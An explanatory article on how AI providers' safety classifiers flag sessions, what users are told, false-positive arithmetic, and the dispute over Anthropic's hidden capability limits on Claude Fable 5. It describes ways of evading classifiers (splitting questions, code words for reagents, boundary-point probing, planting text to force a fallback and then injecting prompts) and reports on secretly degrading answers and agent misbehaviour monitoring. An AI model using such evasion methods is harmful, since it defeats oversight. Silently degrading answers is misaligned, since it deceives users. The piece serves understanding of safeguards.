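# Flagged sessions in AI assistants: what users should be told and how the logs should be handled

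## What happens when a session is flagged

Separate software automatically monitors AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. This software, usually called a safety classifier, scores a session as it happens for signs of a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. A session is one continuous conversation or task, including everything the model read, wrote and did in it. When a score passes a set threshold, the system makes a record called a flag. A flag indicates only suspicion, and some flags are false positives, meaning the session contains no violation.

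When a classifier flags a session, the company that runs the assistant may refuse to answer, hand the question to a weaker model, restrict the account, keep the conversation for longer than usual, have an employee read it, or pass it to the police. The user may notice some of this or none. Companies therefore have to decide what to tell these users and how to handle the logs.

### Provider, operator and user

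The provider is the company that runs the model and its classifiers. An operator is a business or developer that builds a product on the provider's model, such as a shop's customer-service chat. The user is the person who talks to the assistant or sets it a task. Anthropic uses "operator" and "user" this way in the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and counts a developer who builds an app and then uses it as both. Operators accept Anthropic's usage policies and take responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms, but often nobody at the operator is watching a conversation as it happens.

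The classifier is separate from the model it monitors, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because both may be language models. The model writes the answer, and the classifier only assigns scores. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that the company's classifiers are Claude models prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation each. When the model declines because of its training, the refusal arrives as ordinary text, while a classifier's refusal reaches the operator's software as the value "refusal" in the field that gives the reason the answer stopped, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. A refusal in the model's own words therefore need not involve a flag, though a person looking at the screen may have no way to tell. OpenAI's account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, also distinguishes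 refusals trained into the model from the classifiers around it and from detection that runs offline.

### The path of one request

Suppose a security engineer asks an assistant for code that exploits a flaw in her own company's server, to show her managers the danger. Classifiers check her request along with everything else the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 that includes memory, connected services, web search results and files, so text she never typed can trigger a flag.

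Scoring can start before the model has written anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system first scores the prompt alone. As the model writes, it then scores the answer in batches of tokens (word fragments), each together with the prompt. Including the prompt closes a gap in an earlier version, which scored the answer alone. Attackers had instructed the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", and such an answer looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code.

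Scoring every exchange this closely takes a lot of computing, so the system has two stages. A cheap screen covers all traffic and passes whatever looks suspicious to a stronger classifier. In the final design the screen is a linear probe, a small formula applied to the model's own internal activations, which are numbers the model computes anyway on its way to the next word. In its simplest form, the probability that an exchange is harmful, judged at token $t$, is

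$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ stands for the activations, $W$ and $b$ for weights learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In training, the researchers average the value inside the brackets over a run of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word cannot by itself mark a whole answer as harmful.

Each stage has its own threshold. In an intermediate version of the system, Cunningham and colleagues set the screen's threshold so that it caught the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests, and it sent about a tenth of all traffic to the stronger classifier. If the screen flags an exchange by mistake, the only result is a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this step to escalating a case to a manager. The researchers set the stronger classifier's threshold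 so that, running alone, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Many people must therefore be flagged by the screen without being refused.

Other checks run after the assistant has answered. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about an account as a whole, because each message in an influence operation may look harmless on its own. A session can therefore be flagged after the user has received a normal answer and left.

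The least visible response to a flag is to steer the model's answer. When a classifier detects a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model reads before the user's words. The user would still get an answer, but a different one. Anthropic can also refuse the request or use a fallback, which reruns the request on another, usually less capable, model. A request to Opus 5.5 for exploit code may go to the older Opus 4.8, with a notice and a label naming the model that answered. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. OpenAI delays some requests to its GPT-5.6 models. It shows a message that the request needs additional safety checks, runs another automated check, and then either continues the answer or displays "This content can't be shown".

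A high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems rate as risky can also trigger the extra check on every request from the account, whatever the subject. OpenAI gives no fixed length for this period because new risky activity extends it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra also refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Because the model itself refuses, the engineer could hardly tell this account-level restriction from an ordinary refusal unless OpenAI told her. OpenAI does notify users of suspensions and closures, and the email about a temporary suspension includes an appeal link.

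If a flagged user works through an operator's product, the consequences can spread to her colleagues. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends the organisation a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. Operators can limit the damage by attaching a stable identifier for each end user, made by scrambling an email address or internal ID so that OpenAI does not receive the original. OpenAI can then block that one identifier. It says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block is unusually serious for the person behind it.

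What the end user learns in such a product depends on the operator. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the operator's software receives a policy category such as "cyber" and a short explanation, either of which can be empty, and that a fallback happens only if the operator has set one up. The response includes the name of the model that answered, but the operator's product doesn't have to display it.

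A provider may also keep the flagged log longer than it normally keeps logs, let staff or contractors read it, or report it to someone outside the company. None of this changes what appears in the conversation.

### Misuse flags and agent flags

In the engineer's case, the user is under suspicion, but the assistant can be too. Many assistants now work as agents, which use tools to run code, send messages, browse and delete files. OpenAI's system card for Astra describes both dangers, a malicious person using the model for an attack and a model causing harm through an action nobody authorised. A misuse flag is a flag on the user's conduct, and an agent flag is a flag on the agent's conduct.

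OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that produces agent flags. The system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it has misread its instructions in high-stakes situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. The review runs while the agent works and can lag behind, so the agent may finish an action before the system stops the conversation, and stopping it does not reverse the action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring was added to all external deployments of Astra that use tools. The developer documentation excludes requests made through the Chat Completions API, one of the interfaces operators use. The two statements are consistent only if Astra cannot use tools through that API.

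Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduces a setting in its coding tool where a classifier checks each tool call for destructive actions, such as mass deletion of files, before the call runs. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another approach, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The user has a different role when an agent is flagged, because she knows what she asked for and can judge whether the agent did it. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open "Review findings", compare the explanation with what they intended, and let the chat continue if the actions were safe and the option is available. OpenAI's message about content it cannot show includes no comparable findings. Even with an agent flag, the chat may end without a detailed explanation on mobile or under zero data retention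 (an agreement that the provider will not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after answering).

The record of a flagged session may not show who was at fault. An agent that copies a customer database to an outside server may be obeying a thief, misreading an honest request, or following instructions that a stranger planted in a web page. For this reason, OpenAI tells operators that an agent flag does not prove that the user violated policy or that the agent disobeyed.

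### Six things a provider can disclose

A provider can tell the user, or keep back, any of the following, which run from the general to the specific.

1. The provider monitors sessions. Anthropic states on its help page that classifiers run on every user request to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.
2. A classifier flagged this session. Some OpenAI products have put this openly: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The newer message speaks of additional checks and leaves the word "flags" out.
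3. The flag changed the answer. Anthropic's label after a fallback is a disclosure of this kind.
4. The provider is keeping the log, perhaps for longer than it would have without the flag.
5. A person has read the log.
6. The provider has told an outsider, such as the police, a parent or an employer.

Users can sometimes infer the second and third from a refusal or a sudden drop in quality, but they have no such clue to the last three. A provider can disclose any of these with or without giving a reason. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that neither a warning nor the reply to an appeal identified the prompt or policy at issue, leaving them unsure how to keep building ordinary features such as account management and backups. This is one person's unverified account, but it shows how a user can learn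 of a flag and still be unable to act on it.

### Why users and providers want different things

Users need to know what they are relying on. An engineer, for example, should test code more thoroughly if a weaker model wrote it. Users also need notice to contest errors. OpenAI asks people whose legitimate requests it keeps blocking to send its support staff the exact safety message, the time, and the request ID if they have it, so someone who saw no message has little to send.

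Some people who misuse an assistant change their approach when they learn that the provider has noticed. Attackers work by trial and error. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the older Anthropic system, people trying to break it sent 695,000 queries and found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of the attacks worked on every target question and took an average of 27 hours each to find. The tests compared classifiers rather than notices, so they do not measure how much the attackers gained from seeing each refusal. Anthropic charges for certain refused requests, including those its biology classifiers stop, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". OpenAI publishes only a summary of its safeguards report for Astra and withholds details that attackers could use. It also warns operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, an obvious next step for anyone who learns of a block.

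The conflict is much sharper for some disclosures than for others. Users can already see a refusal, so a plain notice beside it gives an attacker little new information. It also lets an honest user know that a classifier stepped in and that there may be something to contest. But telling a suspected fraudster that staff are reading their log, or that the police have it, could alert them to an investigation that nothing on the screen had revealed, which investigators call tipping off.

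## Choosing what the classifier watches and when it fires

A provider has to decide which text the classifier reads, how much of a person's activity to score together, whether to act during the answer or afterwards, and how suspicious the activity must be to trigger a flag. These decisions largely determine how many innocent people get flagged and how strong a flag is as evidence.

### Prompts, answers and tool calls

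A classifier that reads only the prompt can stop a request before the model responds, but it has to predict from the prompt what the answer will contain, and a user can disguise the request. A classifier on the output scores what the model produces. Anthropic combined the two in the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). At every token, the output classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the system cut the answer off once the estimate passed a threshold. On a sample of queries from an attack exercise, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

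A flag on the prompt concerns something the user sent, while a flag on the output concerns what the model wrote, which may go beyond what she asked for. When the output is flagged, she sees the answer break off halfway, and the provider cannot take back the part already on her screen. During the exercise, an implementation error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had fired.

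Attackers found a weakness in classifiers that read the prompt and the answer separately. They split a forbidden question across several functions in a codebase, so that no piece looked harmful, and told the model to reassemble it. This gave Cunningham and colleagues another reason to score each answer together with its prompt.

Classifiers that check tool calls produce agent flags, which have a section to themselves below.

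### Text the user did not write

A provider has good reason to scan files if they can hide forbidden questions. But people give an assistant a lot of material they did not write and may not have read. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5 cover memory, connected services, search results and files. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the same coverage for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026 as its most capable model for general use.

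*A PDF Picked My Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a July test of Fable 5. Kaplan gave the model a one-page handout on undergraduate laboratory methods and asked for a summary of under 120 words that did not expand on lab procedures. The older Opus model wrote the summary instead of Fable 5. Opus also answered when he put the same material on a web page and had the assistant fetch it. Kaplan works for a company that sells monitoring of AI agents, and he tested the classifier before Anthropic revised it in August. Still, Anthropic's documentation would lead one to expect this result.

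Kaplan also describes how an attacker could exploit this. The attacker could plant dull but sensitive text in a file that the agent will read, which moves the work to an older model, and then use a prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads) that works only on the older model. Kaplan did not carry out the second step, but anyone could write the document needed for the first.

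Text that triggers the classifier can also trigger it again on later messages. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may be switched away again while the original request is still in the conversation, and suggests editing the previous message. Editing will not help much if an agent loads the same notes at the start of every task. Kaplan's agents consult his security research notes first, and he writes that he can barely use Fable.

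A flag needs to record where the triggering text came from. Otherwise, neither the user nor a reviewer can tell whether the user's request or an attachment triggered it, and a provider that counts flags against an account will hold users responsible for text other people wrote.

### Single messages and longer patterns

Scoring each message separately is fast and needs no stored history, but it can miss fraud as easily as it can miss the influence operations mentioned earlier. A fraudster might ask for a letter in a bank's style in one session, a translation in the next and a calm telephone script in a third, all of which have honest uses. Some participants in Anthropic's attack exercise also split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts or escalated gradually over many turns.

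Dangerous projects also tend to have many steps. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and they offer the model only as an illustration. But an attacker who needs many answers has to make repeated attempts, which leave a trace that a single request would not.

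OpenAI relies on this kind of trace to count an organisation's repeated high-risk requests to GPT-5. History can also work in a user's favour. Anthropic lists "account trust signals" among the ways it is trying to block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Both uses require the provider to keep some information from each session, and a later section covers how this reduces users' privacy.

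Repeated flags are easy to misread, however, because they may all come from the same classifier error. A microbiologist asks about microbes every day, so a classifier that makes mistakes about microbiology will flag her repeatedly.

The timing of the check also limits the evidence available to the classifier. To block an answer, it has to decide while the text is still arriving, often from an opening that is harmless by itself. A later review can cover the whole session and use a slower, stronger model, but by then the user has the answer.

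### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues started with a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. They used a language model to turn the rules into artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations, then trained their classifiers on those examples. The provider can change what the classifiers treat as harmful by rewriting the rules and retraining.

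The first version refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it hardly usable. But it was hard to break. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none submitted an attack that worked on all ten test questions. A later version, trained to block chemical weapons information, refused more than 95% of attacks in automated tests that used methods absent from its training, compared with 14% for the model without a classifier. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the mistakes mostly affected people asking about legitimate subjects close to the blocked one.

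The 2026 system uses the lightweight screen and stronger classifier described in the previous section. Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, from December 2025 to January 2026. The screen passed about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. It bases its final decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with slightly more weight on the screen's. The two tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores works better than using either alone.

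The researchers compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
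| Linear probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. When they measured the older design themselves, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The large gain is that the new system needs much less compute. The gain in resistance to attack is harder to judge because the counts are so small, with one serious weakness found in about 198,000 queries for the final system and two in 226,000 for the second design in the table.

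The 0.05% also includes correct refusals, so the system refuses less than 0.05% of traffic by mistake, but the figure doesn't show how much less.

OpenAI's biology safeguards also have two tiers, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier checks only whether the content concerns biology. A match doesn't reveal the user's intent, so a provider that stored first-tier matches as flags would be building a list of people interested in biology.

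### The safety margin on Fable 5

A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee fewer false flags, because the provider also chooses where to put the boundary. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic deliberately set that model's classifiers to fire on requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls this band of blocked requests a safety margin. An attack that gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only harmless material, and the attacker needs a much better attack to reach anything dangerous.

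The margin was very wide at launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts sessions and covers several kinds of harm, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, but the gap is large enough to show how much the choice of boundary matters.

The flags also fell unevenly across subjects, which the average does not show. Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to another model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small self-published test, *fable5 classifier fpr*, Fable 5's classifier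 blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked every question in high-school biology but only 73% of those in virology, the more dangerous subject. The sample is too small to say much about that difference, but the classifier evidently reacted far more to a question's topic than to any danger in it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, adds that users had reported sessions stopping in the middle of a task.

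Anthropic revised the biology classifier on 6 August 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the constitution to specify benign uses in detail, got feedback from experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still generally fired on harmful research and on dual-use research, which could serve either a treatment or a weapon. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

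An 85% drop in fallbacks would leave 15 where there had been 100. That figure doesn't show how many of the 15 are mistakes, or whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests than the old one. Anthropic counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content outside the scope Anthropic set, and that scope includes dual-use research. If an honest virologist's dual-use research triggers the classifier and she gets a weaker model, Anthropic counts that as correct. In this report, the flag on her session is a false positive because she has violated nothing.

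Developers can also widen what a classifier blocks. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work, but still trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

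### How many flags are correct

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 sessions and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. That produces 95 true flags and about 5,000 false ones, since 0.5% of the 999,900 harmless sessions is about 5,000. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that contain a violation, is 95 out of about 5,095, or 1.9%.

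In general, if $\pi$ is the share of sessions that are harmful, $s$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

When $\pi$ is very small, the harmless sessions are so numerous that even a tiny $f$ produces more flags than all the real violations together. The provider can reduce $f$, or it can send every flagged session to a second classifier. Suppose that the second classifier confirms 95% of the true flags. How much it helps depends on how many of the false flags it also confirms:

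| Design | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, 0.5% false positive rate | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| One classifier, 0.05% false positive rate | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| Two stages, second confirms 10% of false flags | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| Two stages, second confirms 0.5% of false flags | 90 | 25 | 78% |

The last row optimistically assumes that the second classifier makes its mistakes independently of the first. The harmless sessions that reach the second stage are the ones that already looked harmful, such as one involving a handout on laboratory methods, and a second classifier trained on the same examples is likely to misclassify many of them too. It therefore matters that Anthropic's probe and its stronger classifier make different mistakes. The second stage also drops about 5 of the 95 harmful sessions that the first had caught.

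The figure of 100 harmful sessions is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. With 1,000 harmful sessions in the million, the single classifier's precision rises from 1.9% to 16%. Flags for common fraud can therefore be correct far more often than flags for biological weapons, even if the two classifiers are equally accurate.

If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.5% per session gives a regular user about a 63% chance of at least one false flag over 200 harmless sessions. But errors cluster around certain subjects, so the chance will be lower for most people and much higher for biologists.

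### What a single flag can justify

At 1.9% precision, a measure applied automatically to every flagged session affects about 53 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the measure does to the harmless sessions and what it prevents in the harmful one. A delay of a few seconds or a visible switch to a weaker model inconveniences an honest user fairly little. Inconveniencing 53 harmless sessions this way is acceptable if the harmful one might otherwise yield help with a biological weapon, which is essentially Anthropic's argument for launching Fable 5 with biology almost entirely blocked. The argument is much weaker when the harm is spam.

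A single flag at this precision is even weaker grounds for closing an account, and cannot justify it. Closure harms an innocent user far more than a blocked answer does. It also adds less protection than it seems to, because the block has already withheld the answer and closure only protects against the next attempt.

OpenAI's developer documentation follows a similar order. It describes delaying an answer for further checks as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention", and reserves blocking an individual end user for a "high confidence policy violation". But OpenAI cannot currently reverse this kind of block. Even at 78% precision, the best result in the table, more than a fifth of the blocks would be mistakes. A person should look at the session before a provider takes a step it cannot undo.

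Sending every flag straight to a person is a poor solution. At five minutes each, staff would need about 425 hours to read 5,095 flagged sessions, and they would spend nearly all of that time on the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong. A second classifier that cleared 90% of the false flags would leave about 590 sessions, or 49 hours of reading. The automated check should therefore come first for most kinds of harm. Where one missed session could be catastrophic, a provider may still prefer to have people read more, because the second classifier would discard some real cases.

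The reviewer also needs to see the surrounding session, not only the score. Kaplan's handout and a deliberate request for the same material could receive identical scores, and only the session would show that one user had asked for a short summary of a document. The case for human review is strongest before the provider contacts the police. If the provider reported every flag from the single classifier in the example, about 98 of every 100 reports would concern a session with no violation.

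## Telling the user that a flag changed the answer

When a provider acts on a flag during a conversation, the user may get no answer, a labelled answer from a weaker model, or a worse answer with no sign of the change (silent degradation). Anthropic announced silent degradation for some requests to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and dropped it within two days. Most of the arguments for and against telling users came up in that dispute.

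### What the user can tell from the answer

A security engineer who asks for exploit code and is refused knows that she didn't get it, and she can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. If the provider openly switches to another model, she gets code and knows which model wrote it. If the provider switches without telling her, she has to judge from the style and quality of the answer whether the model changed, unless the product shows the model's name somewhere. If the provider weakens the model she chose, the name doesn't reveal the change because it is still correct.

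| What the provider does | What the user sees | What she can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | No answer, or one that breaks off | Rephrase, complain, use another tool |
| Falls back visibly | An answer and the name of the model that wrote it | Check the work more closely, retry, report the flag |
| Switches models without a label | An ordinary answer, perhaps in a different style | Look for the model's name, if the product shows it |
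| Degrades the answer silently | An ordinary answer from the model she chose | Very little, unless she already suspects it |

The quality of an answer is a poor clue to whether a flag changed it. In a comment on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, one user describes a visible switch to the older Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The user says the work was good and that they would not have known about the switch without the notice.

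Test results also support this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results and safeguards published with the model, covers both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, less than four points below Mythos 5, even though a classifier handed the rest of the task to the weaker Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials.

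Suppose the engineer wanted to work out from her results alone whether she was getting work at the 88.0% level or the 82.7% level. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, the standard formula for the number of tasks she would have to run at each level is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 700$$

That gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The difference is easier to detect on harder tasks. On FrontierCode's most difficult tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, so about 100 tasks per model would be enough (treating the scores as success rates). But she would also need a set of answers she knew were undegraded, which ordinary users don't have.

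### The hidden limits on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It said in its launch post that classifiers would pass requests on three subjects to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). It promised to tell users every time this happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that a fourth subject, the development of frontier (the most advanced) LLMs, appeared only in the 319-page system card. Anthropic's examples were building systems for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), building infrastructure for training across many machines, and designing specialised chips.

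Willison (2026) quotes the original passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Under that passage, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model on this subject, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The distillation safeguard, which is easy to confuse with these because it is also aimed at competitors, was visible from the start.

Anthropic named three methods by which it might limit the model's effectiveness:

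- Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers $v$ added to the model's internal activations $h$ as it writes, so that the model continues from $h + \alpha v$. The direction of $v$ determines which behaviour changes, and $\alpha$ determines how much.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights, often added alongside the original ones, which a provider can then switch on for selected requests.

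With all three, the user still gets a fluent answer from the model she asked for. The passage did not state how much worse the answer would be. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic justified having limits on safety grounds, because it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky models without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic argued that a technical limit also works on the people most willing to break those terms.

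A hidden limit would have been in some tension with the rest of the card, where Anthropic lists Claude undermining research at other AI developers among the risks if the model were misaligned. The limit would have had a similar effect on purpose. Early prototypes also caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. Anthropic found no increase in apparent distress with the version it launched.

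### Objections and reversal

Critics found the passage within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of the reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Some objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried, which would increase the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, complained that the limits would obstruct people building AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopoly.

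Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds and studies open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to run visible filters, even oversensitive ones. But he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI", and wrote that he could not trust it in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did for biology. Elie Bakouch, who works on model training at the startup Prime Intellect, described the hidden changes as lying to the user, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*.

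Anthropic adopted the change that Lambert had asked about. On 10 June it told reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and operators' software would receive a reason for the refusal. On 11 June it published a corrected card with a changelog recording the replacement. The new text does not include an estimate of how many requests the visible version flags, but Anthropic warned of more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

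The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic added disclosure but kept the restriction. The disclosure answers Lambert's main complaint but not Howard's. Willison welcomed the disclosure but also wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

### The argument from probing

Anthropic's explanation deserves a careful look, because any provider could use it to defend a hidden measure. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

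1. People can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice tells them which requests trigger it.
2. A safeguard that people can probe has to be more robust, and the quick way to make it robust is to make it broader.
3. A broader safeguard hits more innocent users.
4. A hidden safeguard can therefore be narrower, and innocent users are better off with it.

The first premise is correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that evolves prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. It found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers that worked across many questions. Ordinary users do something similar by accident. One commenter under the post asked Fable 5 about debugging, saw a cybersecurity notice, opened a new chat to explain what had happened, and got help. That is a good outcome for an honest user,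 but a dishonest one could try the same thing.

Hiding the safeguard makes probing harder but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who gets a notice can tell from one request whether the classifier fired, while one who has to judge by quality needs something like the 100 to 700 tasks calculated above. Commenters under the post disagreed about how much this would slow a serious competitor. One thought a Chinese laboratory would recognise the pattern within hours, but another doubted it because the laboratory would never have seen the undegraded model do AI research.

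Anthropic's allegations suggest that its main targets could do the work. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, The Next Web reports. Comparing two sets of 700 tasks, at 100 exchanges per task, would take 140,000 exchanges, less than 1% of that total. Hiding the notice would still slow an attacker down, because mapping the classifier's boundary would take many such comparisons, but it would leave an individual researcher with no practical way to find out that a flag had changed the answer.

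The second premise was true at launch but is weaker as a general rule. Anthropic could make a visible classifier robust quickly by using a wide safety margin, as it did for biology, but with more time it could do better. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The breakdown does not cover LLM development. The safeguards are still visible, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. If Anthropic's claim holds, visible classifiers can become much narrower without becoming weaker.

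*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* also asks why, if hidden limits resist attack better, Anthropic did not use them for cybersecurity, where the danger seems greater. A possible answer is that a degraded answer about an attack may still be dangerous, so the provider must withhold it completely, while slightly worse training code still slows a competitor down. Silent degradation therefore best suits cases where the provider can tolerate giving some help, which are rarely the most dangerous ones.

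The third premise is also right, as far as it goes. Anthropic itself expected more false positives from the visible version. The trouble is in the conclusion, which counts how many innocent users a safeguard hits and leaves out how badly it hurts each of them. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are innocent and flagged, $c$ the average harm from each, and $D$ the harm to everyone else from not knowing whether their own answers are sound. The hidden version is better for innocent users only if

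$$q_{\text{hidden}}\,c_{\text{hidden}} + D < q_{\text{visible}}\,c_{\text{visible}}$$

Even if the visible version flags ten times as many innocent requests and $D$ is zero, it does less harm when an unnoticed bad answer is more than ten times as harmful as a labelled fallback. The difference seems likely to be that large for the work Anthropic was limiting. A researcher who sees a label loses a few minutes or settles for Opus, while one who doesn't may run faulty training code for days and then blame the method.

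The term $D$ is probably not small. The same LessWrong post describes safety researchers who hesitated to use Fable 5 at all because they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the limits. Anthropic had disclosed that the limits existed but not when they applied, so anyone working near the subject had reason to doubt any disappointing answer.

Secrecy also removes the evidence needed to check whether $q_{\text{hidden}}$ is as low as the provider believes. Users who see notices can report mistakes, which helps the provider correct its classifier. With hidden limits, nobody outside Anthropic could have tested its claim of "very few false positives" or noticed if the limits gradually spread to other subjects.

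The risk that users will probe a classifier is a reasonable basis for keeping its details confidential, but it doesn't justify presenting a deliberately weakened answer as the model's normal work. If the provider has no classifier that is robust enough to probing when users can see that they've been flagged, it can accept more false positives for a while, restrict who may use the model, or delay the release.

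### What hidden limits cost researchers

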